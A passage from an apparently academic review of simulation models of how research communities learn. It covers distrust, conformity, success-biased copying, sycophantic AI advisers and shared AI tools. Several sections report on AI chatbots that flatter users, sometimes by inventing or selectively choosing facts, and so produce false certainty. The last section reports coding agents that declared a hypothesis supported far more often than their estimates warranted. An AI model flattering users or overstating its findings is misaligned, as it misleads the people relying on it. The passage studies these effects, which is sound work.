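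In the model, a scientist is less sure that a reported result is real when the person reporting it holds a different credence from hers. O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. Their formula simplifies to:

change in credence = (1 − m × d) × change if she fully trusted the result

In the model, d is the distance between two people's credences, and m is the strength of distrust. If m × d is at least 1, a person ignores the other's result.

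Suppose that m is 2 and that B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. Jonas starts with a credence of 0.60 that B is better. He tests it ten times and gets seven successes, which raises his credence to 0.88. Ines starts at 0.30. If she fully trusted his result, she would move to 0.68, but she moves only to 0.45. If Jonas gets seven successes again, she just passes 0.50 and begins testing B herself. If she had started at 0.25, his first result would have moved her only to 0.36. The gap between them would then be 0.52, so she would ignore his next result, and the gap would keep widening as he became more certain.

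Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in a permanent split, 40% in a true consensus and 10% in a false one. These shares depend on the settings, and a run with even one holdout counts as a split. But without distrust, every run ended in consensus. Everyone could see everyone else's data, so the splits did not come from missing information.

A split can last only if m is above 1, so that some people ignore others completely. When m was 1, communities always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long as communities without distrust. Stronger distrust left more people with the wrong belief. In a harsher version, scientists treat a report from someone they distrust as evidence for the opposite conclusion. This pushed the sceptics' credences below 0.01 and usually left even more people with the wrong belief.

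Distrust can only do harm in O'Connor and Weatherall's model because nobody in it deserves distrust. Holman and Bruner's 2015 model includes someone who does, and the ability to ignore a source was crucial there. Scientists in that model distrust sources with surprising data, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's distrust colleagues because of their opinions, even when their data are ordinary. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest instead distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's. They also suggest asking a neutral panel to review the evidence, in the hope that both sides would trust people whose views are closer to their own. They simulated neither remedy, and the first would do little against a company whose favoured method most scientists had already adopted.

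Distrust can also weaken the public's understanding of science. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, added citizens who see every result but, like the scientists, distrust people with different beliefs. Citizens did best when the scientific network was moderately connected. In poorly connected networks, scientists received too little information, and in dense ones, unlucky results spread too widely. Yet even in good networks, on average no more than half the citizens came to favour the better theory, and adding scientists did not raise that share above half in the standard networks.

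Ferrari and colleagues' formula omits one factor from O'Connor and Weatherall's, so a citizen who completely distrusts a report treats it as false and shifts their belief slightly in the opposite direction. They report that the original formula gave only slightly different results.

### Doing what colleagues do

People may also accept the evidence and still not act on it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made student doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and the death rate from childbed fever fell sharply. It had been about 10%, against 3–4% in a neighbouring clinic run by midwives. His colleagues elsewhere rejected the practice. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor examine how far a wish to fit in could produce such an outcome. The figures here come from their corrected 2023 version.

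Their scientists learn from data by Bayes' rule but choose what to do by adding a social reward:

value of using A = estimated success rate of A + k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

The value of using B is defined in the same way, and k is the strength of conformity. A scientist who thinks B is better therefore still uses A whenever B's estimated lead is smaller than 2k times A's majority among her neighbours.

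A person with nine neighbours might correctly believe that B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%, a lead of 5 percentage points. If k is 0.0005, she uses B even if all nine neighbours use A, because their influence can outweigh a lead of at most 0.9 points. If k is 0.1, she uses A if five neighbours use A and four use B, because even that majority of one outweighs a lead of up to 20 points. At this higher k, the community tends to keep whichever practice was more common at the start.

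The simulations show the same pattern. In random networks of ten scientists with these success rates, everyone ended up using the better theory in 96% of runs when k was 0.0005, but in only 55% when k was 0.1, which is little better than chance. The odds are worse with more theories. When k was 0.5, communities choosing among five theories found the best one 19% of the time, compared with more than 88% without conformity.

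Some of these communities settle on the worse theory even though several members privately believe the other is better. Those members never test it, so their colleagues never see the data that might persuade them. Other communities split between the two theories. When Weatherall and O'Connor joined two tightly knit groups by a single link, strong conformity left the groups using different theories in 25% to 50% of runs. The person at the end of the link can see that B works better, but all her other neighbours use A, so she does too, and her group learns nothing about B from her.

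Sparse networks help here, but for a different reason from Zollman's. With k at 0.1, scientists in the ring ended up using the better theory in 87% of runs, compared with 57% in the wheel. Where the two practices meet in a ring, a scientist has one neighbour using each, so the social pressures cancel and she follows the evidence. The scientist at the wheel's hub feels pressure from everyone else and influences them all. A community worried about conformity would therefore want fewer links, whereas one facing a biased laboratory would want more.

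Weatherall and O'Connor also let scientists occasionally ignore their neighbours and act on their own beliefs. When this was rare, the results barely changed. As it became more common, groups became more likely to learn the truth, because scientists who privately favoured B produced data on it. Conformity still did harm in most networks. It was also less harmful when one theory was clearly better.

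Conformity is only one possible explanation for what happened to Semmelweis. His theory clashed with contemporary ideas about disease, so other doctors may have started with very low credences in it, or thought him a crank and discounted his figures. The remedy would differ in each case. More data might persuade a sceptic, but would do little to change the behaviour of a doctor who already believed in handwashing and feared standing out.

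### Copying theories that look successful

Scientists can also go wrong together by building on the best work they can find. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated this in 2,301 communities of 20 to 200 scientists, none of whom deceive anyone or care about fitting in.

Each simulated world has three to eight variables. In some regions the variables are related in a regular way, and elsewhere there is only noise. Each scientist runs experiments and fits a small neural network to the data, and this network is her theory. Scientists copy parts of other people's theories when their own seem to do badly. Louis and Dubova varied the scientists' success bias, which is how strongly they preferred to copy the theories that looked best.

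A theory's perceived success is how well it fits the data its holder has collected. Its actual success is how well it predicts new points from the part of the world that the holder's group studies. The two differed even when scientists learned nothing from one another, and the gap was larger in worlds with more variables. One reason is overfitting, in which a flexible theory fits both the pattern and the noise in its holder's data. Colleagues then copy the theory because its perceived success is high.

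Success bias made theories look better on average without improving them. It lowered the median error among the worst quarter of theories, from 168 in communities with no success bias to 114 in those with strong bias, but raised it among the best quarter, from 68 to 88. Colleagues who copied the same few theories also came to make much more similar predictions, which left fewer alternatives from which a better theory might have developed. The outcome is closest to lock-in on theories that are mediocre rather than plainly false.

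Louis and Dubova then had a computer search for the settings that maximised perceived success. The search settled on strong success bias and the most flexible theories allowed. Compared with communities given randomly chosen settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success.

They also found that influence in these communities was about as unequal as citations are in five real fields. This is weak evidence that real scientists behave the same way, because citations are unequal for many other reasons, including a paper's age. The size of the gap between perceived and actual success is also hard to interpret, since the paper describes one as an absolute error and the other as a percentage. Comparing the same score across communities avoids that problem.

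Louis and Dubova suggest selecting broad families of theories while preserving the variety within each, but they did not simulate this remedy. In their simulated communities without success bias, the best theories were better and the worst were worse, and more variety may have the same effect. That trade-off suits a field that needs one excellent theory more than a field where avoiding failures matters most.

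Another limitation of the model is that its scientists judge a theory by the same data they used to build it, whereas real modellers often set some data aside for testing. Testing on separate data would expose much of the overfitting before anyone copied the theory, but it would not reveal failures in regions where nobody had run an experiment.

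## Models of an adviser that confirms what the researcher believes

A researcher who copies no one can still go wrong if her adviser agrees with whatever she says and she mistakes that agreement for evidence. The adviser may be a human colleague, but recent models mostly concern AI systems because of their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy.

### Why average belief stands still while individuals grow certain

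In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat flattery as a sampling problem. A user has some initial evidence and a credence in each of several hypotheses. She picks one hypothesis, with a probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the adviser which one she picked. An honest adviser would ignore her choice and show her examples drawn from the real world. The confirming adviser instead draws examples from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates by Bayes' rule as if the examples came from the real world.

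Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one, and 1,000 researchers each have a credence of 0.30 that it is. The treatment succeeds in 60% of cases if it is better and 40% if it is worse. About 300 of the researchers tell their adviser that it is better, and the adviser shows them examples with a 60% success rate. The other 700 say that it is worse and see examples with a 40% success rate.

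| Examples seen | Average credence of the 300 who said "better" | Average credence of the 700 who said "worse" | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Long run | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

With an honest adviser, all 1,000 would have followed the path of the first group and learned the truth.

The overall average stays put because of a cancellation in Bayes' rule. After seeing an example d, a user's new credence in a hypothesis h is:

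new credence in h = p(d | h) × p(h) / P(d)

Here p(h) is the user's old credence in h, p(d | h) is the probability of the example if h is true, and P(d) is the overall probability she gave to seeing that example. To find the average new credence, we multiply the new credence after each example by how often that example appears, and add up the results. Users voice each hypothesis in proportion to their credence in it, and the adviser draws from the hypothesis they voice, so each example appears with probability P(d), just as they expected. The two P(d) terms cancel, leaving p(d | h) × p(h), which adds up to p(h) over all the examples. The average new credence is therefore the same as the old one.

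Each individual still grows more certain, because her examples all come from the hypothesis she voiced and so fit it better than they fit any rival. An honest adviser's examples would accumulate in the same way as evidence for the true hypothesis.

The first result depends on researchers sometimes reporting the hypotheses they think less likely. If all 1,000 researchers reported only the view they thought likelier, they would all say "worse", and the average would fall from 0.30 towards zero. Flattery would then move the average towards whichever view most researchers already held.

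This model does not assume that the user has confirmation bias or that the adviser lies. Suppose a chemist thinks that a catalyst works only on alcohols, when it works on many kinds of compound. An adviser could show her only real successes with alcohols indefinitely, and she would take the absence of other examples as support for her narrower rule. Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction on people (see "Experiments on how people use repeated and confirming information").

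### A simulated conversation with a flatterer

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the conversation itself. They wanted to explain reports of chatbot users who became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts with a credence of 0.50. Each round has four steps:

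1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "true" or "false" with probabilities that match her current credence.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each favours the right answer with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot replies. If it is being impartial, it reports one of the two facts at random. If it is flattering her, it says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent a fact to do so.
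4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The researchers varied the share of flattering replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting and counted how many users at some point became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

Each reply raises or lowers the odds of an answer by a factor of 1.5, so a user becomes more than 99% certain of it once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of users ever become that certain of the wrong answer. When the chatbot always flatters, its replies contain no information about the world, so half of users become certain of the wrong answer and half of the right one. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion a user first expresses, but chance can still change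 her mind in the early rounds. The model's rules imply that about 74% of users end up certain of the first opinion they voiced.

Even when only 10% of replies flattered, significantly more users became certain of the wrong answer than with the impartial chatbot, though this count includes users who later recover. A user who is almost sure of the wrong answer states it nearly every time, so every flattering reply supports it, as do 40% of the impartial ones. Supportive replies make up more than half of the total only if the chatbot flatters more than one time in six. Below that rate, impartial replies eventually correct her, but above it her error can last forever. As a rough guide to how often real chatbots flatter, the paper cites another team's estimate of 50% to 70%.

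To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, a control condition had the chatbot make random claims instead of flattering ones. Some users still became certain of something false, but fewer than with flattery at every rate, because random errors do not follow the user's opinion and so do not reinforce themselves.

### A flatterer that tells only the truth

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that flatters only by choosing whichever of its two true facts better suits the user. Fewer users became certain of the wrong answer than when the chatbot could invent facts, but the number still rose with the rate of flattery. Like the propagandist who passed on only convenient studies, this chatbot misleads by selecting which true information to share, but it has no conclusion of its own to promote.

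The protection comes largely from the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. When a user voices the wrong answer, both facts contradict her 36% of the time, and a truthful chatbot then has to give her a fact that contradicts her. If it had ten facts, all ten would contradict her less than 1% of the time. The table shows the share of users, calculated from the model's rules, who would ever become 99% sure of the wrong answer in a conversation with no time limit.

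| Share of replies that flatter | Chatbot may invent facts | Two true facts to choose from | Ten true facts to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% | 30% |
| All | 50% | 15% | 49% |

An AI system that can search a large scientific literature is closer to the last column than to the middle one. A rule against false statements would prevent little of this harm from such a system, although it would have other benefits. A rule about which evidence the system selects, such as requiring it to report the strongest evidence on each side, would prevent more.

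### A user who knows about the flattery

The other remedy is to warn the user. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the warned user knows how the chatbot works but has to infer from its replies how often it flatters her. On average she infers this quite well. If it flatters her nearly all the time, she notices that its replies follow her own opinions and learns to disregard them, so her belief stays near 0.50.

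Warned users became falsely certain far less often, in at most about 1.5% of conversations at any rate of flattery. When 10% to 50% of replies were flattering, they still became falsely certain significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At those rates, the chatbot is honest often enough to be worth listening to, but the user cannot tell which replies to discount. Above 60%, false certainty became less common because the flattery was obvious.

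A theorem about Bayes' rule implies that someone who starts at 0.50 and understands her source correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. In this model, the limit applies to the average over all the rates of flattery she considered possible. It does not apply to the unwarned user, because she misunderstands her source. So although the paper stresses that even ideal reasoners are vulnerable, most of the danger in its simulations comes from not knowing about the flattery. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users are also less consistent than ideal ones. The paper describes two men whose delusions continued to grow after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

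Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies and found, surprisingly, that a truthful flatterer harmed a warned user more than one that invented facts. They suggest that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions, which makes the flattery harder to detect.

The difficulty is that she is unsure how often the chatbot flatters her. If she knew that it always flattered and never lied, she would learn faster from it than from an impartial one. A reply that supported her would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.31 instead of 1.5, but one that contradicted her would have a ratio of 2.25, because she could infer that both facts went against her. A researcher should therefore take it seriously when a habitual flatterer disagrees with her.

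### What flattery does to a researcher who chooses what to test

In these models, evidence arrives whatever the user believes, whereas in the bandit model beliefs also determine which evidence anyone collects. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a bandit network whose members have confirming advisers. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which studies language models as players of a two-armed bandit, lists as future work even the simpler step of comparing how biased and randomised advisers affect people. The calculations below are therefore only illustrations.

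Suppose that theory B succeeds 51% of the time and is better than the established theory A, but a researcher has a credence of 0.45 in B. Five times in a week, she tells her AI adviser that she leans towards A, and it agrees each time. Each agreement should have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it favours neither theory, but she gives it a ratio of 1.5 in favour of A, the same weight as a reply in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. Her odds on B fall from 0.82 to 0.82/1.5^5, or 0.11, which is a credence of 0.10.

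Returning her to 0.45 would take about 51 more successes than failures. B averages only two more successes than failures per hundred trials, so this would take about 2,500 honest trials. She will run none herself, because she favours A.

The conversations increased the evidence her colleagues must supply to persuade her to test B, which she was not testing before either. When her credence in B was 0.45, six more successes than failures would have taken it past 0.50, and B produces that lead in about 300 trials on average. At 0.10 she needs a lead of 56, or about 2,800 trials. If none of her colleagues favours B, only a chance finding like Warren's can persuade her to test it, and the finding would have to be much more striking than before.

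Advice is also much quicker to obtain than data. One mistaken agreement outweighs the evidence that about 500 trials of B provide on average. A doubter who consults her adviser once for every 100 trials she reads about will therefore grow more confident of A even as evidence for B accumulates.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed ratio of 1.5. A researcher who knew that her adviser always agreed with her would use a ratio of 1 and would not change her belief.

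### Passing flattered beliefs on to other people

Flattery by a chatbot can also affect people who never use it. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a friend to the model by Chandra and colleagues. The user talks to the chatbot for 50 rounds and then to the friend for 10. In each round with the friend, she reports, without flattery, an observation of the kind her current beliefs lead her to expect. The friend, who starts with a credence of 0.50, treats it as honest evidence. Across 120,465 simulated trials, Konigsberg measures "contagion" as the gap between the friend's average credence in the truth and what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot.

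| | Users at least 99% sure of the wrong answer | Contagion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned user, chatbot always flatters | 50.6% | 11.4 |
| Warned user, chatbot always flatters | under 0.2% | 9.8 |
| Unwarned user, chatbot always flatters but only with true facts | not given | 1.6 |

Konigsberg concludes from the second row that a warned user protects herself but hardly protects her friends. On this account, her moderate opinions are still biased, and her friends accept them because they sound reasonable.

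The model does not support that explanation. The friend never discounts anything she hears, however extreme, so moderate opinions have no advantage. The warned user also has no bias towards the wrong answer. A chatbot that always flatters treats true and false opinions alike, so on average both the user and her friend end where they began, at 0.50. Contagion of 9.8 points means the friend would have reached about 0.60 if the user had learned from an impartial chatbot, so the harm to the friend is mostly missed information rather than a false belief.

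The way the user reports can still mislead her friend. A warned user at 0.50 has learned nothing, yet in this model she offers ten observations, about half favouring each answer. By chance, these leave about one friend in six more than 80% sure of the wrong answer. If the user had said that she didn't know, her friend's belief would not have changed.

Warning the user and making the chatbot truthful together reduced contagion to a level Konigsberg could not distinguish from zero. Some estimates were slightly negative, meaning the friend ended up a little nearer the truth than with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg attributes this to noise, but it may be partly real, because a contradiction from a truthful flatterer can reveal a lot.

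### Networks with well-informed hubs

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a single user of a flattering AI, in which flattery above a critical level strengthens the user's initial view. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same researchers, extends that model to a network. They describe it as the first model in which people are influenced by both a flattering AI and their neighbours.

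Each person's belief is a number, positive if she is deluded and negative if she is in touch with reality. It changes continuously under three influences:

change in belief = pull of the AI's feedback + J × (sum of her neighbours' differences from her) + random noise

J is the strength of conformity. The first term can keep a person at either of two resting points, one deluded and one realistic. A few of the best-connected people are "teachers", who ignore their neighbours and move towards reality at a constant speed.

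In simulated networks of 1,000 people, the community stayed deluded without teachers and recovered when a small fraction of the hubs became teachers. Recovery came suddenly, once the teachers had moved far enough for the deluded equilibrium to disappear. Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for when this happens, which matched their simulations well in large networks but less well when conformity was weak or when people's neighbours were mostly neighbours of one another.

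They also ask how to use a fixed budget, which they define as the teachers' share of all connections multiplied by their speed. Teachers with 10% of the connections and a speed of 0.8 use the same budget as teachers with 20% and a speed of 0.4. In the simulated case, the smaller, faster group rescued the network sooner. According to the formula, this holds only if the teachers start out more deluded than the average person is at the tipping point. If they start out less deluded, a larger, slower group does better.

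The teachers' success depends a lot on the model's assumptions. They are always right, and their confidence in the truth grows without limit, so they would eventually bring any network to their view. A hub that moved just as steadily towards an error would lead the community into that error, as Bala and Goyal's Royal Family can. Nobody in the model tests a theory, so it cannot show whether flattery would stop a community from gathering the evidence that its teachers need.

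### Whether private flattery harms a community

An AI that pools everyone's beliefs tends to move a community toward agreement, whereas private advisers that each confirm one person's view tend to preserve disagreement. The communities in Zollman's models failed by agreeing too soon, so such advisers might help them by delaying agreement.

Suppose ten researchers see all of one another's results. Five have a credence of 0.55 in theory B, which succeeds 51% of the time, and five have a credence of 0.45. The first five test B and reconsider after every trial. If each of the ten hears five mistaken agreements of the kind described above, the first group's credence rises to 0.90 and the second group's falls to 0.10.

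| | Chance that B's supporters ever abandon it | Trials of B needed, on average, to win over the doubters |
|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 79% | 300 |
| Five agreements each, then none | 11% | 2,800 |
| Five agreements each, then one more for every 100 trials of B | almost zero | the doubters almost certainly never come round |

In the first row, a short run of bad luck usually ends research on the better theory. In the second, the theory's supporters have become too confident to give up easily, and the community finds the truth in 89% of cases, though about nine times more slowly. Nobody's confidence is justified, but the supporters' data are genuine, and the doubters are eventually persuaded by them too.

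Moderate confirmation bias helped simulated communities in a similar way, but it delayed agreement. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor 2026) presents a version of the model for students in which every unbiased community agreed within 10,000 rounds, while up to 5% of the most biased ones still disagreed after 30,000. Gabriel and O'Connor advise against such stubbornness when a group needs a decent answer soon.

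In their model, a scientist with confirmation bias may ignore a colleague's results, but everything she accepts is real, and she always has some chance of accepting the next result, so the community is bound to agree in the end. A confirming adviser, by contrast, adds evidence that isn't real, and can keep adding it for as long as the researcher keeps asking. In the third row of the table, the supporters test B forever and the doubters read every result, but the community still stalls.

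A lasting split may still be better than agreement on a worse option. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) simulated two communities choosing between the same options and measured how much they lost by not always choosing the best one. In three scenarios chosen as illustrations, the loss was 450 when both communities found the best option, 5,998 when they stayed divided, and 11,988 when both settled on a worse one. The last figure is about double the second mainly because twice as many people were wrong. By this comparison, flattery that keeps a community divided helps only if the community would otherwise have settled on the worse theory, and it greatly increases the loss if the community would have found the better one.

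Flattery protects bad theories as well as good ones. If B were the worse theory, its five supporters would normally drop it after about 300 trials. If the adviser had agreed with each of them five times, they would need about 2,800 trials, and if it kept agreeing, they might never drop it. In medicine, their patients would receive the worse treatment all that time. If all ten researchers had started out favouring A, there would have been no minority for flattery to preserve, and it would only have made them harder to persuade.

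Both sides of this argument assume that advisers only agree. Real advisers also give different people the same information, which may bring their views closer together. According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average, even though it was measurably sycophantic. Demand may also limit sycophancy, since people in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a model less useful and less enjoyable when the experimenters made it more sycophantic. If these results hold for researchers, private advisers would entrench errors less than the illustration suggests, but they would also do less to keep minority theories alive.

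The case for harm is stronger. The benefit requires flattery that stops after a few conversations, a community that already includes supporters of the better theory, and colleagues who exchange data rather than opinions. Researchers can consult an AI adviser many times a day, while 100 trials may take months, so continuing flattery could easily influence their beliefs faster than the evidence does. Reserving some funding for unpopular theories, as discussed earlier, can preserve the same diversity without misleading anyone.

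## Simulations of research communities that share AI tools

A shared AI adviser that never flatters or makes mistakes can still harm a research community by giving everyone the same good advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this in communities searching for the best way to study a problem, rather than choosing between two theories.

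### Searching through combinations of decisions

In the model, a research strategy is a string of 20 yes-or-no decisions. A team developing a drug, for example, must choose which prediction software to use, which animals to test the drug on and how to recruit patients. How much each decision contributes to the strategy's value depends on other decisions too. Modellers call this an NK landscape, where N is the number of decisions and K is how many others affect each one. In the main results, K is 9.

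A case with two decisions shows why such problems are hard. Suppose the four possible strategies have these values:

| | Tests on mice | Tests on fish |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction software | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| New prediction software | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A team that uses the old software and mice is at a local optimum because changing either decision alone would make its strategy worse, even though changing both would raise the value to 0.9. With 20 decisions there are 1,048,576 possible strategies, and many of them can be local optima like this one.

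In a bandit model, results are noisy, and a community fails when unlucky results lead everyone to believe that the better theory is worse. In this model, a researcher learns the exact value of any strategy she tries, and the community fails when it settles on a fairly good strategy before anyone has found a better one. Both communities need transient diversity, the first to outlast misleading data and the second to try more combinations.

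Each simulated community has 100 researchers, who start with random strategies. By herself, a researcher can change only the decisions within her expertise, usually ten. In 10% of rounds, she looks at the colleagues she is linked to and copies the whole strategy of the most successful one. In the other rounds, she either consults the AI or tries changing one decision within her expertise. Each of these actions takes up the whole round, and she keeps a change only if it improves her strategy.

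The AI advises on ten of the 20 decisions, such as the choice of software. The uniform version finds the most successful researcher in the whole community and recommends her choices on those ten to everyone who asks.

### When uniform advice helps

The AI can advise on only one half of the problem, and the results depend on how separate that half is from the other. When K is 9, each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, including itself. Modularity is the average share of those ten that lie in the same half as the decision. At a modularity of 1, the halves are independent problems, and at 0.7, three of the ten decisions lie in the other half on average.

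Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI. When modularity was 0.8 or more, light or moderate use of the AI led the community to a better final strategy. At 0.7 or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm.

Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions researchers differed on and for how long. Diversity fell in every setting, including those where the community ended up better off, so a fall in diversity does not by itself show that a tool is harming a field. Diversity fell most on highly modular problems, where the advice was most useful.

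The AI also produced large gains in the first tenth of the rounds, whether or not it helped in the end. Communities whose members could each change only five decisions kept a small part of this gain, while those whose members could change 15 often finished behind similar communities without AI. These more capable researchers would have explored most of the problem alone, so the advice helped them less and becoming alike hurt them more. A field that judged the tool by its first results would therefore overrate it.

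### Premature convergence and lost exploration

Uniform advice does harm partly by making the community converge too early. The leading researcher's settings early in a run are probably good but not the best. Researchers who adopt them improve, but the community loses the less developed strategies that might have led to something better. Everyone is watching one person, as in Bala and Goyal's Royal Family, but here a real success spreads instead of a run of bad luck. Heavier use makes this worse, and the benefits of the AI shrank as use increased even when the two halves of the problem were fully independent.

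The AI can also waste time that researchers would have spent exploring, so that fewer of them make discoveries for their colleagues to copy. In the two-decision example, the leader uses the new software and fish, so the AI recommends the new software to a team that works with mice. The team finds that switching would lower its value from 0.7 to 0.5 and rejects the advice, but it has used up the round. Without AI, researchers spend 90% of their rounds trying changes of their own. That share falls to 45% if they consult the AI in half of those rounds, and to 11% at the heaviest use in the simulations.

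Better fact-checking would not prevent this harm, because neither process requires the AI to say anything false, and no researcher accepts advice that makes her strategy worse.

### Randomised and personalised advice

One possible remedy is for the AI to recommend the settings of a random researcher from the top tenth. In fully separable problems, this preserved the benefits of AI even under heavy use. In less modular problems, it helped no more than uniform advice, because a team working with mice gains nothing from a wider choice of settings that suit fish.

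Personalised advice improved the final result across a much wider range of modularity and use. This version of the AI looks at a researcher's whole strategy and recommends the one change, among the ten decisions it covers, that would help her most. When researchers used it lightly, diversity stayed the same or rose slightly. It was weakest in fully separable problems, where randomised advice did slightly better, probably because personalised advice quickly leads each researcher to the nearest local optimum. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better, and both versions worked best when researchers focused their own efforts on the decisions the AI could not advise on.

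To check that fit was responsible, Fazelpour and colleagues tried an AI that copies all ten settings from a colleague, like the uniform adviser, but picks the colleague whose settings would work best with the rest of the user's strategy. This AI did far better than the uniform adviser.

This comparison still favours personalisation. The uniform adviser only passes on what somebody has already found, whereas both personalised advisers have access to the exact value of combinations that nobody has tried. Part of their advantage therefore comes from this extra information, which a real adviser would have to estimate. When the simulated adviser sometimes recommended a random change by mistake, it did slightly worse but the pattern remained.

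An earlier version of the model, in O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues' *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), gave less encouraging results. Its simulated AI advised on only four of the 20 decisions. When people consulted the AI instead of learning from colleagues, a personalised AI helped only if they used it rarely. Under heavy use, communities did best when half their members had no AI. When people consulted the AI instead of exploring alone, communities with personalised AI tended to do best, followed closely by the half-and-half communities. So a tool's effect may depend on which activity it replaces, as well as on how good its advice is.

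### An adviser that summarises its users' opinions

The researchers in these models can see how well a strategy works, but Qiu and colleagues, whose lock-in theorem appeared earlier, simulated people who have opinions and no evidence. They gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, different opinions on a question from an internet debating forum. In each round, another copy of the model read all the opinions and wrote a summary. The agents consulted this summary as the view of an expert authority and revised their own opinions. They ran 200 rounds on each of four topics and had a larger model score every opinion from 0 to 1.

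Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. When the topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her legacy by not retiring, the agents started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and finished close together at about 0.9.

Belief averaging alone would normally have left the group near 0.5. The way the models summarised or revised opinions must have pushed the group away from the middle, and Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour popular views. A very small push would be enough. If each summary exaggerated the group's distance from 0.5 by 2%, and everyone adopted the summary, an average opinion of 0.51 would reach 0.90 in about 186 rounds.

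The simulation shows how a community could come to agree without learning anything. It can't show a community agreeing on something false, because the topics are matters of opinion and no new evidence arrives. Qiu and colleagues propose adding evidence as a next step.

Copies of one language model may also agree more readily than people would. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged medical statements and saw a summary of their neighbours' answers. Giving copies of one model different professions, such as chemist or physician, made them change their minds more often but hardly changed how much the group agreed. Most of these groups agreed completely from the start. When the agents ran on a mixture of 15 differently trained models, only about 70% shared the most common answer at first, and that share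 rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over ten rounds. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that the responses of language-model agents vary 20 to 300 times less than people's.

It is also unclear whether language-model agents follow the rules that network models assume. Network shape had only a small effect in the simulations by Savcisens and colleagues, and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) argues that the classical theory of consensus fails in populations of language models. Simulations with these agents are therefore weak evidence about how a ring or star network would affect human researchers.

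### Whether AI coding agents choose the same methods

Fazelpour and colleagues assume that everyone who asks the uniform adviser gets the same answer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested how similar the work of real AI systems is. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with identical data. Each agent carried out the whole study 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Alizadeh and colleagues compared these runs with the work of 20 of the human teams.

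A specification is one complete version of an analysis, including its data, variables and statistical method. The similarity score in the table is the number of methodological choices that two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specifications per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Typical similarity of two specifications | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
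| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Used every available country | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents did not converge on a single approach, and that Codex's approaches were as diverse as the human teams' while Claude Code's were more diverse. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates.

The first row only weakly supports the claim about diversity, because it measures how many analyses one run tries, whereas a field's diversity depends on how much its researchers differ. If 50 laboratories used the same agent and it ran the same 50 checks for each, every paper would look thorough but the field would have explored little. Codex's analyses were much more alike than the human teams' by the similarity score, while Claude Code's were about as varied as the human teams'. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries,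 and the choice of countries had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams.

The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When the instructions asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, but the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%. Many of these runs never stated in advance what would count as support. A verdict produced this way is close to uninformative confirmation, although here the agent was following an explicit instruction. Codex's verdicts changed much less, with the share of runs declaring support rising from 15% to 25%. Merely telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis changed few verdicts.

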